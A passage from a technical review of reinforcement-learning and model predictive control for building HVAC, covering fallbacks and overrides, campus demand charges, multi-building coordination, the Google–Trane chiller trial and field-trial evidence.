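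In a slow building, the temperature at which the fallback starts can matter a lot. If it starts when the one-zone house reaches 18 °C, with 0 °C outdoors, the house needs about nine hours at full power to return to 20 °C. If it starts at 19.5 °C, recovery takes about two and a half hours. An earlier trigger protects occupants better but leaves the policy less room to save energy. Safeguards can also be slow to start, as in the Berkeley test cell, where the safety rule took an hour to act.

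The fallback must also be able to detect the problem, so it needs its own temperature sensor and a carbon dioxide sensor to protect the supply of fresh air.

### Overrides and learned preferences

An override lets occupants correct problems that the sensors and reward miss. It should send its command straight to the ordinary controls, because a policy trained with too small a comfort weight may not respond to a higher setpoint. Even a direct override cannot quickly warm a house that heats up slowly, and it does not help people who are asleep, cannot reach the controls or do not know they can use them.

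Overrides and complaints can also show what people prefer. Shi and Jones used residents' comments to set the comfort limits in the Swiss house. The lower limit was 21.5 °C in dull weather but 19.5 °C in strong sunshine, and the comfort temperature accounted for both floor and air temperature. They chose these rules by hand, but a controller could learn similar ones from enough feedback.

Getting enough feedback is difficult. The occupants of the Indiana house reported discomfort three times in 30 days. Two of those times, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had requested for that time. Their stated preference therefore didn't reliably predict how they would feel, and three reports are too few to learn a better predictor. Mulayim and colleagues asked the occupants to respond only when uncomfortable, so a day without a report could mean that they were comfortable, away from home or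 tired of filling in the survey.

A controller that counts the absence of complaints as approval will tend to move conditions towards the point where people complain. Suppose it lowers the temperature limit by 0.1 K after each day without a complaint and raises it by 0.5 K after each complaint. It will settle at about one complaint every six days. If a household turns the heating down to 16 °C because of its bills, the controller could also record this as a comfort preference. Learned preferences should therefore adjust the comfort band only above the health minimum.

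## What changes when the controller runs a campus?

Buildings on a campus share equipment and often one electricity bill. Constraints and fallback controls can protect each building separately, but well-run buildings can still together overload a chiller or create an expensive peak in electricity demand.

### What the buildings share

Many campuses make hot and chilled water in central plants and pump it to the buildings. In a water-cooled chiller plant, one loop of water collects heat from the buildings, chillers move that heat into a second loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a plant with up to three chillers, three cooling towers and three pumps on each loop. The controller sets how many of each to run, how cold the water should be and how fast it should flow.

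Campus buildings receive the same heating or cooling water but have different needs. A laboratory may ventilate day and night, a dormitory is busiest in the evening, and a lecture hall can fill and empty within an hour. Water tanks and batteries let the campus make or buy energy hours before using it, and solar panels supply most of their electricity around midday. A controller that fills the battery overnight may leave no room for the solar power.

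Many large customers also pay a demand charge, a monthly fee for their highest power draw. This is awkward for a learner. With hourly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a charge that arrives at the end of a 30-day month counts for less than 0.1% of its value at the start. A better reward subtracts the charge as soon as the campus sets a new peak:

r = −(energy cost) − d max(0, P − M),

where P is the present power draw, M is the month's highest draw so far and d is the charge per kilowatt. Over the month, these penalties add up to the actual demand charge. The observation has to include M, because another hour at 500 kW costs nothing extra once the campus has already reached 500 kW.

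### Ten buildings in the same cheap hour

Suppose each of ten buildings needs 50 kWh of electricity to preheat before it opens, and each has the same 50-hour time constant as the one-zone house. Electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour in the last hour before opening and $0.15 in the hours before that. A policy rewarded for one building's energy cost and comfort will heat at 50 kW in the last hour, when electricity is cheapest and heat has the least time to escape.

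Together, the ten buildings draw 500 kW. With no other load, a demand charge of $15 per kilowatt adds $7,500 to the monthly bill, but no building's own reward includes this charge.

If the buildings instead preheat in pairs, one pair in each of the last five hours before opening, the peak falls to about 108 kW. The earliest pair needs 8% more electricity to make up for the heat it loses before opening. Over 30 nights, the campus pays about $690 more for energy and $5,900 less in demand charges.

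Splitting the demand charge equally among buildings rewards each one too little for shifting its load. If one building alone preheats an hour earlier, it lowers the campus peak by 50 kW and saves the campus $750 a month. The building's share of that saving is $75, but its own electricity costs about $80 more.

Staggering preheating across buildings is worthwhile only if preheating them together would set the campus's peak for the month. If the campus draws 900 kW every afternoon, a 500 kW preheating load in the morning adds nothing to the demand charge. The controller therefore needs data on the campus's total load, and a fixed rule against simultaneous preheating could waste money.

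*CityLearn v3* (Fonseca, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in a simulated community of 17 members with solar panels, batteries and electric cars. A simple rule that responded to prices cut the annual electricity cost from €28,700 to €24,400 but raised the peak from 104.7 to 121.4 kW. Two rules that also responded to solar power and peaks cut the cost to about €22,000 and kept the peak near its original level, but about 6% of cars left with less than their minimum charge. None of these controllers learned, but a learned policy rewarded only for lower energy costs would have the same incentive to concentrate demand in cheap hours.

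Longer time steps make peaks in power demand look smaller. Fonseca and colleagues averaged one synthetic year of power data over different intervals. The highest value was 96.8 kW with hourly averages, 188.2 kW with 15-minute averages and 281.5 kW in the original 15-second data, although the annual energy was the same. If the electricity company bills on 15-minute averages, training a policy with hourly steps could underestimate the demand charge by about half.

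### One central policy or many cooperating ones

A central policy receives readings from every building and a reward for the whole campus, so it can learn the staggered schedule directly, but the number of settings makes this difficult. The chiller plant above has seven continuous settings and five equipment counts. With only four values for each continuous setting, there are about 7 million combinations, and a second identical plant would raise this to about 50 trillion.

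An actor network avoids listing the combinations, but it still has to learn the effect of every setting from one reward. In *PIRS* (2026), a single SAC policy controls the air conditioners and batteries of five simulated homes. Each training run lasts 50,000 hourly steps, or about 5.7 simulated years.

A central policy's network may also become the wrong size when the campus changes. In one CityLearn v3 simulation, a building joined, a second building gained a car charger, a third lost one, and a fourth lost its solar panels. The list of actions grew from 26 entries to 30 and then shrank to 29.

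Giving each building its own policy keeps each network small. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of carbon markets, notes that memory use then grows only in proportion to the number of learners. It also warns that independent learning can still have credit-assignment problems, in which it is unclear how much each learner's actions contributed to a shared result.

If all ten policies learn from the campus reward, each needs roughly ten times as much data to isolate its own effect as it would if the other nine stayed fixed. A single policy that adjusts many dampers at once has a similar problem.

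A difference reward reduces this problem by comparing the campus result with an estimate of what would have happened if one building had acted differently. This estimate is simple for a demand charge because the campus draw is the sum of the meter readings. In the preheating example, a building that preheats an hour earlier would be credited with the full $750, which is much more than its $80 cost.

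Even with correct credit assignment, learners change one another's environment. If all ten buildings learn on the same night that the low-price hour has become expensive, and all shift their load an hour earlier, the 500 kW peak shifts too. Stored transitions also go out of date, because they record how the neighbours behaved under their old policies. This weakens one of SAC's main advantages in a single building, which is that it can reuse old data many times.

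One compromise is to train the controllers centrally but run them locally. During training, a shared critic receives data from every building, while each building's actor uses only that building's readings. MAPPO applies this arrangement to PPO. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026) points out that during training the participants must share private data, such as battery levels and consumption. Sharing this data should be easier on a campus with one owner than among separate households.

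*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a general benchmark for learners with partly conflicting goals, finds that central training produces better results on some tasks but not others. Combining reinforcement learning with collective planning can also help. In *Optimization without Future Compromises?* (2025), where simulated consumers choose among 12-hour patterns of electricity use, this combination achieves about 36% lower combined cost than MAPPO. The cost counts power peaks and the minutes by which consumers shift their demand, but not room temperature.

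### Twenty-five homes in CityLearn

*Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts* (Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy, 2026) compared these approaches on 25 simulated homes in a cold climate like Vermont's. Each home had a heat pump, solar panels and a battery. The controllers had to hold the district's total electricity demand constant while keeping the homes between 20 and 24 °C. The learning controllers trained on January data and then ran through February without further training.

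The central MPC controlled every heat pump and battery using perfect forecasts. SAC ran separately in each home but used a shared reward. A hybrid controller used central MPC for the batteries and a separate SAC policy for each heat pump.

| Controller | Average demand error | Hourly demand error | Time outside comfort band | Violation per home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 42.3% | 74.6% | 14.1% | 26.8 K h |
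| Central MPC | 8.8% | 56.7% | 24.8% | 105.9 K h |
| Independent SAC | 24.8% | 61.5% | 17.5% | 46.9 K h |
| MAPPO | 37.8% | 71.7% | 19.2% | 125.6 K h |
| Hybrid | 4.8% | 57.1% | 16.8% | 102.5 K h |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the hybrid offers the best balance. That conclusion relies heavily on the average error, in which hours above the target cancel hours below it. The root-mean-square hourly error was almost the same for the hybrid and central MPC, and only slightly higher for SAC. The hybrid also had more than twice as much comfort violation as SAC. When a home was outside the comfort band, it was off by an average of about 0.9 K with the hybrid and 0.4 K with SAC. A district that cares about comfort could reasonably choose SAC.

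The advanced controllers made demand steadier but kept the homes less comfortable than the fixed rules did. MAPPO's central critic gave it no overall advantage, since SAC did better on both demand and comfort. But all the learners trained on a single month, with only 720 different hours, so the ranking might change with more varied data.

The burden was also uneven. Central MPC repeatedly made its largest changes in the same few homes, mostly those with high demand, and it left a different, lower-demand home persistently too cold. The learners' shared reward averaged comfort over all 25 homes, so it can be high even when one home is too cold.

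According to Mohammadi and colleagues, an earlier competition, the CityLearn Challenge 2022, attracted more than 600 participants, and all the top solutions were also hybrids, while pure reinforcement learning did worse. They also cite a field trial in which a learned controller ran 13 buildings on a district-heating network and reduced peaks and energy use while preserving comfort.

### Who gives way under a shared limit

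A plant-level reward can concentrate most of the discomfort in one building even when it weights every building equally. Suppose a boiler plant has to deliver 40 kW less heat than the campus needs. A heavily ventilated laboratory loses 20 kW for every kelvin it is warmer than the outdoors, while a dormitory and a lecture hall lose 5 kW/K each.

The plant can meet the limit by letting the laboratory settle 2 K below its comfort band. Sharing the shortfall equally would leave all three buildings 1.33 K too cold, a total of 4 K. A reward that penalises the sum of the violations therefore favours leaving only the laboratory too cold. Squaring the violations spreads the shortfall slightly, leaving the laboratory 1.8 K too cold and the other two buildings 0.4 K. To share it equally, the designer has to penalise the largest violation or give each building its own limit.

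Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, treat this division as something to learn. They trained PPO policies for three CityLearn buildings that had to keep their combined demand near a cap. As in other constrained methods, a multiplier λ rises when the district exceeds its allowance. Building i then trains on the reward

r_i − N λ ρ_i c,

where r_i is its own comfort reward, c is the district's demand above the cap, N is the number of buildings and ρ_i is the building's share of responsibility. The shares add up to one. To choose them, the method copies the learners, trains the copies briefly with the current shares, and adjusts the shares in the direction that should improve total comfort.

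The total comfort reward averaged −16,870 with equal shares and improved to −14,510 with learned shares. Demand above the cap hardly changed, at 28.4 and 28.7 kWh, and stayed within the allowance of 28.76 kWh. In the episode that Cao and colleagues examined closely, the method gave shares of 0.40 and 0.39 to two buildings that had been overcooling their rooms, and 0.22 to one that was already too warm. The first two used less electricity and became more comfortable.

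That division is sensible, but it didn't require the hard choice, because less cooling was better for the occupants of both buildings. Better training in each building might have removed the overcooling without a shared penalty.

The averages come from three training seeds, and the result also depends on the method's exact settings. When Cao and colleagues tried six nearby settings, all six exceeded the demand allowance on average, and three gave less total comfort than equal shares did. Maximising total comfort could also sacrifice one building's comfort if the others gained enough.

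### The Google and Trane trial

DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems, to test reinforcement learning on two real chiller plants. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use in each five-minute step. Luo and colleagues kept everything else in separate constraints because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values for violations. The constraints were 59 limits on the settings, such as the permitted range of a water temperature, and 24 on the resulting sensor readings.

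The controller had no actor network. Every five minutes, it generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings. Ten neural networks, which had learned from records of the plant, predicted the average power each combination would use over the next 15 minutes and the most extreme value of each limited reading. The controller kept a combination only if

μ_c + σ_c ≤ u

for every upper limit u, where μ_c is the average prediction and σ_c is how much the ten networks disagreed. It then usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use plus disagreement. In 5% of steps, it instead favoured promising combinations on which the networks disagreed, to collect more informative data.

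If no combination passed, or if a reading broke its limit by more than a tolerated amount, control went back to the plant's sequence of operations, the fixed rules that normally run it. Staff at either company could also switch the learned controller off.

Training on old records was difficult. Many settings had stayed the same for months under the ordinary rules, so the networks learned to ignore them and still predicted the records well. Luo and colleagues discovered this by testing whether the networks' predictions matched basic engineering facts, for example that two chillers use more power than one when there is little cooling to do. They selected the networks' inputs more carefully and eventually trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the ordinary rules. They retrained the networks every day, and a month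 of operation supplied roughly 10,000 examples.

A hand-written rule, rather than the learned policy, chose how many chillers to run, because chillers could not start and stop more than once every two hours and the forecast covered only 15 minutes.

Each test lasted three months, with the learned controller and the ordinary rules alternating daily. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller saved about 9% at one site, apparently the university, and 13% at the other, apparently the commercial building. It met the limits on sensor readings about as often as the ordinary rules did. The partners had improved those rules while preparing the sites, so savings could be larger at a typical plant.

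Part of the gain came from running the cooling towers harder. This used more power but saved more in the chillers, which could work with colder water. The controller also learned to compensate for miscalibrated sensors. When a chiller's sensor read about 1 K higher than the one on the main supply pipe, the controller raised that chiller's setpoint to match.

The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment ran near capacity and the controller had fewer choices. Both trials ran in seasons of changing weather, so they do not show what the controller would save over a full year. The percentages refer to the chiller plant's energy, which accounts for only part of a campus's electricity bill. With a 15-minute horizon and no demand charge in the reward, the controller could meet the current load efficiently, but it could not learn to fill a storage tank overnight or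 plan around a monthly peak.

The plant may also meet its constraints while one building is uncomfortable. Suppose chilled water at 7 °C keeps a laboratory at 24 °C with its cooling valve fully open. The cooling depends roughly on the temperature difference between the air and the water, here 17 K. If the plant raises the water to 9 °C to save energy, the laboratory will warm to about 26 °C before it gets the same cooling. Buildings with half-open valves can open them further and stay at 24 °C. In the trial, the controller sometimes raised the supply water to its limit of 7.2 °C, so comfort depended on the managers having set that limit low enough for the most demanding building. Luo and colleagues report how often the plant met its limits, but not how comfortable each building was.

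The trial succeeded without a simulator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists reliance on accurate simulators among the main limits on reinforcement learning's successes. Google and Trane used expert labour in place of a simulator, including long negotiations over the constraints, some of which conflicted so badly that no action was possible. Luo and colleagues concluded that no standard algorithm would have worked without major changes. They proposed building simulators and making new sites easier to set up. Some of the team published a simulator of an industrial cooling system in 2022.

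Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), one of whom works at Trane Technologies, write in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* that neither method has been widely adopted for HVAC. They still list peak shaving as an emerging goal for future field trials, along with coordinating HVAC equipment with other energy resources such as batteries.

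## How have these controllers done in real buildings?

Very few learned controllers have run a building. In *AI-driven HVAC control optimisation for enhancing energy efficiency and indoor environmental quality*, Otoo, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent work on HVAC control with machine learning of all kinds and found that only 8 of 130 studies had reached a field or testbed trial. Khabbazi and colleagues found that 4% of 2,892 papers on MPC and reinforcement learning describe field demonstrations. They reviewed 104 of these field papers, 24 on homes and 80 on commercial buildings, which covered 206 tests. Only 23 of those tests used reinforcement learning, three of them in homes.

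The field results are also more modest than the rest of the literature suggests. The studies that Otoo and colleagues reviewed report an average energy saving of 40%. Khabbazi and colleagues excluded tests they considered unreliable and gave longer tests more weight, and found average energy savings of 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings. The two reviews cover different methods and buildings, so the gap between their averages does not show how much simulations overstate savings.

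### Why reported savings shrink

Khabbazi and colleagues applied three filters in turn:

| Requirement | Tests removed | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline is a measurement, not a simulation | 54 | The model's error can be as large as the saving |
| The controller runs the whole building or a large part of it | 70 | Neighbouring rooms supply some of the heat |
| The test lasts at least seven days | 13 | The controller uses up heat stored in the building |

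They also excluded 16 tests with incomplete reports, which left 53 tests from 30 papers. The other 71% of the papers used methods that could have produced unreliable estimates.

A simulated baseline is risky because the errors in building models are often about as large as the 10–20% that advanced control typically saves. Researchers also adjust these models by hand, and Khabbazi and colleagues warn that they could unintentionally make the baseline look worse in doing so.

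The second filter matters most in commercial buildings, where tests on part of a building saved an average of 27% of the energy, compared with 13% for whole buildings. Tests on part of a building can overstate savings because heat flows in from neighbouring rooms. Suppose a room loses 0.1 kW/K to the outdoors and exchanges heat at the same rate with a neighbouring room kept at 20 °C. When it is 0 °C outdoors, keeping the first room at 20 °C takes 2 kW of heat. Keeping it at 18 °C takes only 1.6 kW, an apparent saving of 20%, but the neighbouring room now needs another 0.2 kW, so the true saving is 10%.

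Short tests can also overstate savings if the building ends the test colder than it started. If the one-zone house starts at 20 °C and ends at 19 °C, the next controller has to replace 10 kWh of heat, which takes 3.3 kWh of electricity. At 0 °C outdoors, this makes the first controller look 3.5% better over three days but only 0.3% better over a month. The error can be larger in concrete buildings, which store far more heat. In homes, reported cost savings averaged 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones, though the buildings differed too.

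The tests that passed all three filters saved an average of 16% of energy costs in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. The average for homes includes no reinforcement-learning tests, because the three done in homes lasted only three to five days each, too short to pass the last filter. None of the filters required buildings to stay as comfortable as before, so some of the savings may come from colder rooms in winter or warmer ones in summer.

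Only 9% of the papers include confidence intervals for their savings, and only 13 of the 104 discuss the cost or difficulty of installing and running the controls.

### Forty-three days in homes

Mulayim and colleagues counted 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed trials of reinforcement learning in homes, including a 30-day trial that the field review did not cover. The first trial was the three-day test of on/off cooling in Leuven. In a 2020 trial in Knoxville, Tennessee, a DQN switched an air conditioner's setpoints between high and low values for five days. It reduced costs by 11–21%, but the baseline was a simulation.

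The other two trials took place in Dübendorf. In 2022, a DDPG controller adjusted floor-heating valves for five days and used 27% less energy than a measured baseline. The 30-day trial of ceiling heating, published in 2025, is the strongest of the four because it was long and its results were compared with measurements, but it covered only one residential unit in a research building.

The 13-day deployment in Madrid in 2026 adds experience in an occupied house, but it had no comparison controller.

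### A month each in one Indiana house

Mulayim and colleagues say they were the first to compare reinforcement learning with MPC in an occupied home. The house has a heat pump and a much less efficient electric backup heater. In the winter of 2022–23, the house alternated between MPC and its existing thermostat. Ibex-RL, which plans with a building model learned from past records, controlled it from 23 January to 23 February 2025.

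The team left out days with communication problems and days when a controller ran for less than 20 hours. That left 65 days for the existing thermostat and 23 each for MPC and Ibex-RL. Because the weather differed, the team fitted a curve to each controller's daily electricity use:

E = (β₀ + β₁ T_out) / COP(T_out)

E is the electricity used in a day and T_out is the average outdoor temperature. The numerator estimates how much heat the house needed, and dividing by the COP converts that heat into electricity. The team fitted β₀ and β₁ separately for each controller, then compared the curves between −7 and 5 °C, as if all three controllers had run at the same outdoor temperatures.

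This first comparison rewards a controller for letting the house get colder. The second replaces the outdoor temperature with ΔT, the outdoor temperature minus the indoor temperature:

E = (β₂ + β₃ ΔT) / COP(T_out)

It compares the controllers at equal indoor-outdoor temperature differences, with the house 14 to 26 K warmer than outdoors. Each electricity figure in the table is the average over that range.

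| | Existing thermostat | MPC | Ibex-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per day at the same outdoor temperatures | 55.8 kWh | 44.7 kWh | 43.5 kWh |
| Saving | – | 20% | 22% |
| Electricity per day at the same indoor–outdoor differences | 51.2 kWh | 44.7 kWh | 47.4 kWh |
| Saving after adjustment | – | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Average PPD, from return-air temperature | 7.6% | 9.3% | 14.1% |
| Highest PPD, from return-air temperature | 21.8% | 24.7% | 29.2% |

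The adjustment matters for the one-zone house, which uses 32 kWh of electricity a day at 20 °C indoors and 28.8 kWh at 18 °C when it is 0 °C outdoors. The first comparison would show a 10% saving at the lower setting, but the second would show none, because the house uses 1.6 kWh a day per kelvin of indoor-outdoor temperature difference at both settings.

The adjustment removes about two-thirds of Ibex-RL's apparent saving and just over a third of MPC's. These shares are rough because the two comparisons cover different ranges of conditions, but they still indicate that Ibex-RL's small lead before the adjustment came from a colder house.

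Some of that cooling was deliberate, because MPC and Ibex-RL followed the occupants' timetable of 18 °C from midnight to 06:00 and 20 °C from 07:00 to 23:00, whereas the existing thermostat held a constant 21 °C. The trial did not test a programmable thermostat with the same timetable, which could have achieved part of the saving without planning or learning, though a sudden morning warm-up might have switched on the backup heater.

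The adjustment can also be too strict. If people want a cooler bedroom at night, lowering the temperature then is a real saving, but the second formula doesn't count it. The formula uses only the day's average temperature, so it gives the same result whether the house was cool while everyone slept or cool at dinner.

The 95% interval for Ibex-RL's saving runs from 14% to 30% before the adjustment and from about −1% to 15% after it, so the adjusted saving could be zero. MPC's adjusted interval is narrower and reaches about 20%, but it overlaps with Ibex-RL's, so the trial only suggests that MPC is more efficient. The calculation also cannot account for changes in the house or its occupants during the two years between the trials.

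### How comfortable the house was

The house was most comfortable under the existing thermostat and least comfortable under Ibex-RL. MPC, which kept adjusting its comfort weight, stayed just below its 10% PPD target. Ibex-RL used a fixed price for discomfort, so its reward did not respond directly to PPD.

Ibex-RL's comfort results look better when calculated from the thermostat's own temperature reading. The average predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) is then 10.1% instead of 14.1%, and the highest is 17.4% instead of 29.2%. The thermostat often stopped the heat pump before the rest of the house was warm enough.

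Mulayim and colleagues consider the lower figure acceptable because the thermostat controlled the heat pump. But they give thermostat-based figures only for Ibex-RL, so comparing its 10.1% with MPC's 9.3% would be misleading. The return-air figures also better reflect what the occupants experienced, because people use more of the house than the area around the thermostat.

On one cold day, Ibex-RL set the daytime temperature to 19 °C although the occupants had asked for 20 °C. It used 79.4 kWh, compared with 85 kWh for MPC on a similar day. More impressively, it used the backup heater only briefly, around 09:00, while the existing controller switched that heater on three times on its comparison day and MPC switched it on once. In milder weather, Ibex-RL raised the morning setpoint in two steps so the heat pump could warm the house without the backup heater.

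The occupants reported discomfort three times. The first report came on the second day, when Ibex-RL was still adjusting its cost weights and choosing low setpoints. The other two came in mid-February, when the house was at the temperature the occupants had requested.

Mulayim and colleagues did not observe the same initial discomfort with MPC. They point out that this comparison favours MPC, because engineers can disturb occupants while collecting data and tuning a controller before its official trial.

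### Downtime and labour

The Ibex-RL trial lost about a week to five interruptions. Each took half a day to two days of work to resolve, so one month of operation required 2.5 to 10 days of repair work.

The savings exclude the days that the failures affected. That makes sense for comparing how well the controllers work, but a household pays for energy every day. If the existing thermostat ran the house for seven days out of 30, a 22% saving on the other 23 days would be about 17% over the month.

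The MPC trial required about 150 student-days of one-time work before its controller could run. The reinforcement-learning team reused equipment and software from that trial but still needed about 45 student-days to adapt the learning software. The students were deploying an advanced controller for the first time, so an experienced company would probably work faster.

Mulayim and colleagues expect that setting up Ibex-RL in another house would take about six engineer-days, including time for the instruments, and that MPC would take about nine. They put the cost of an engineer-day at more than $1,000. At their electricity price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, Ibex-RL's unadjusted saving is worth about $220 over 120 days in the tested temperature range, and MPC's about $200. The savings would therefore take roughly 27 winters to pay back the labour cost alone with Ibex-RL, and 45 with MPC.

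Cheaper hardware would not solve this problem, because installing a controller can also take a lot of labour. One commercial MPC project in the review by Khabbazi and colleagues spent only $975 on controller hardware, and its infrastructure was expected to pay for itself in 13 months of heating. Another project needed 239 person-days for preparation, modelling, software and installation. That much work is easier to justify in a large building, where the energy bill is much bigger than in a single house.

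### Trials in offices and test rooms

Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning controller on a cooled concrete slab in the HiLo unit in Dübendorf (*Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, 2024). They trained it with soft actor-critic (SAC) in a simple thermal model fitted to data from the building, then ran it for a two-month cooling season. It improved temperature control by 68% compared with the best of their rule-based controllers, without using more energy.

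A slab responds slowly, so cooling has to start well before the room gets too warm. Both a learned policy and model predictive control (MPC) therefore have a good chance of improving on reactive rules. In the team's simulations, soft actor-critic (SAC) used 29% more energy than an ideal MPC for similar temperature control.

The later heating trial in the same unit would not meet the field review's first criterion, because it used a digital twin to compare its controller with others.

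The Berkeley trial compared nine days under the learned policy with a measured baseline of 22 days under ordinary rules. Guo and colleagues fixed the daytime setpoint at 22 °C so that the policy could not save energy by choosing a warmer room. However, the 60 m² test cell is below the 100 m² minimum that Khabbazi and colleagues set to exclude small test chambers, and it held mannequins instead of people, who might complain or open windows.

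To check air quality in the trial, Guo and colleagues released 112 litres of carbon dioxide an hour during working hours to imitate six people. The learned policy saved energy, and on mild days it also kept the carbon dioxide concentration lower because it opened the outdoor-air damper for cooling.

This benefit depended on cool outdoor air. The policy's failure in hot weather is hard to quantify because the comparison includes only two hot days with the learned policy and one with the ordinary rules.

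Another field test shows how much the choice of baseline matters. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* compares the original controls on a rooftop unit and its terminal boxes with a learned controller and with rules from ASHRAE Guideline 36, a set of recommended control sequences. The rules include the trim-and-respond logic described in the first section.

Compared with the original controls, the new rules reduced average hourly HVAC energy use by 45%, and the learned controller reduced it by 66%. Better rules alone therefore achieved most of the saving. The learned controller still used about 38% less energy than the new rules, which would be a substantial gain if it held all year. The study's annual estimates come from a calibrated building model, so they have the same weakness as other simulated results.

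### Learning, MPC or better rules?

The Guideline 36 result supports trying better rules first in a building that still runs on a fixed timetable. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe conventional feedback control as inexpensive and well codified, though it works less well when equipment behaves nonlinearly or control loops affect each other.

MPC has the most field evidence, with 183 of the 206 tests in the review. It also did better than Ibex-RL in Indiana once indoor temperature was taken into account. In *Comparative analysis of model-free and model-based HVAC control*, an older comparison for homes that shift their electricity use to help the grid, a DQN achieved about 62% of MPC's daily cost saving.

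The gap between model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning can be much smaller. Mulayim and colleagues cite a test in a commercial building in which a form of MPC cut energy use by just over 50% and soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, cut it by 48%. Communication errors often caused the failures in that test whichever algorithm was running, so switching algorithms would not have fixed them.

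The best argument for reinforcement learning over MPC in the Indiana house is that it needed less engineering. When the team later reused its MPC software to cool the same house, it spent only two days on the setup and did not tune the model by hand. The resulting model was too inaccurate to deliver the earlier savings. Ibex-RL's setup also takes an estimated two days, so it might do better than MPC when both get only that much setup time, but nobody has tested this in a house.

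Ibex-RL is also closer to MPC than most learned controllers are, because it plans with the same kind of building model. Its result supports using learning to adjust a planner, but gives little reason to expect a model-free policy to do as well with a month of data.

The chiller-plant trial by Google and Trane is stronger evidence for using learned controllers on equipment that is hard to model. However, it also required a lot of expert labour, and it did not compare the learned controller with MPC.

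### What a trial should report

Khabbazi and colleagues recommend a measured baseline, control of a whole building or a correction for heat from neighbouring rooms, and at least a week of testing, preferably a month or more. The Indiana trial meets these standards, yet most of its 22% saving disappeared when the comparison accounted for a colder house. A sound report therefore also needs the following:

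- **Comfort under every controller.** Researchers should use the same sensors throughout and publish the requested temperatures as well as the measured ones. They should show results by room and time of day, and include carbon dioxide wherever a controller can change the ventilation.
- **A good conventional alternative.** The existing controls show what the owner would save by switching. Well-tuned rules with the same timetable and comfort limits show how much of that saving requires learning or MPC.
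- **Every day of the trial.** One result should cover the days when the controller worked, and another should include failures and time spent under the fallback controls.
- **Uncertainty.** The report should give a confidence interval for the saving and for the difference between two advanced controllers.
- **Labour and maintenance.** Researchers should separate one-time development from the work that each new building would require, and record the time spent on repairs after installation.
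- **The building and its tariff.** Insulation, heat capacity, climate and electricity prices all affect how much a controller can save, so other owners need them to judge whether the result might apply to their buildings.

Alternating controllers in blocks of a week or two during the same season would reduce the effects of changing weather and occupants' habits on the test results. Leaving out the first few days of each block would limit the influence of heat stored in the building under the previous controller.

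Such a trial would probably need to last longer than a month. After 23 days in Indiana, Ibex-RL's saving was still uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, more than the 5.4-point gap between its adjusted saving and MPC's. If the days are roughly independent, halving that uncertainty would take about four times as much data, or around 90 days with each controller. Alternating two controllers in one house would therefore take most of two winters.
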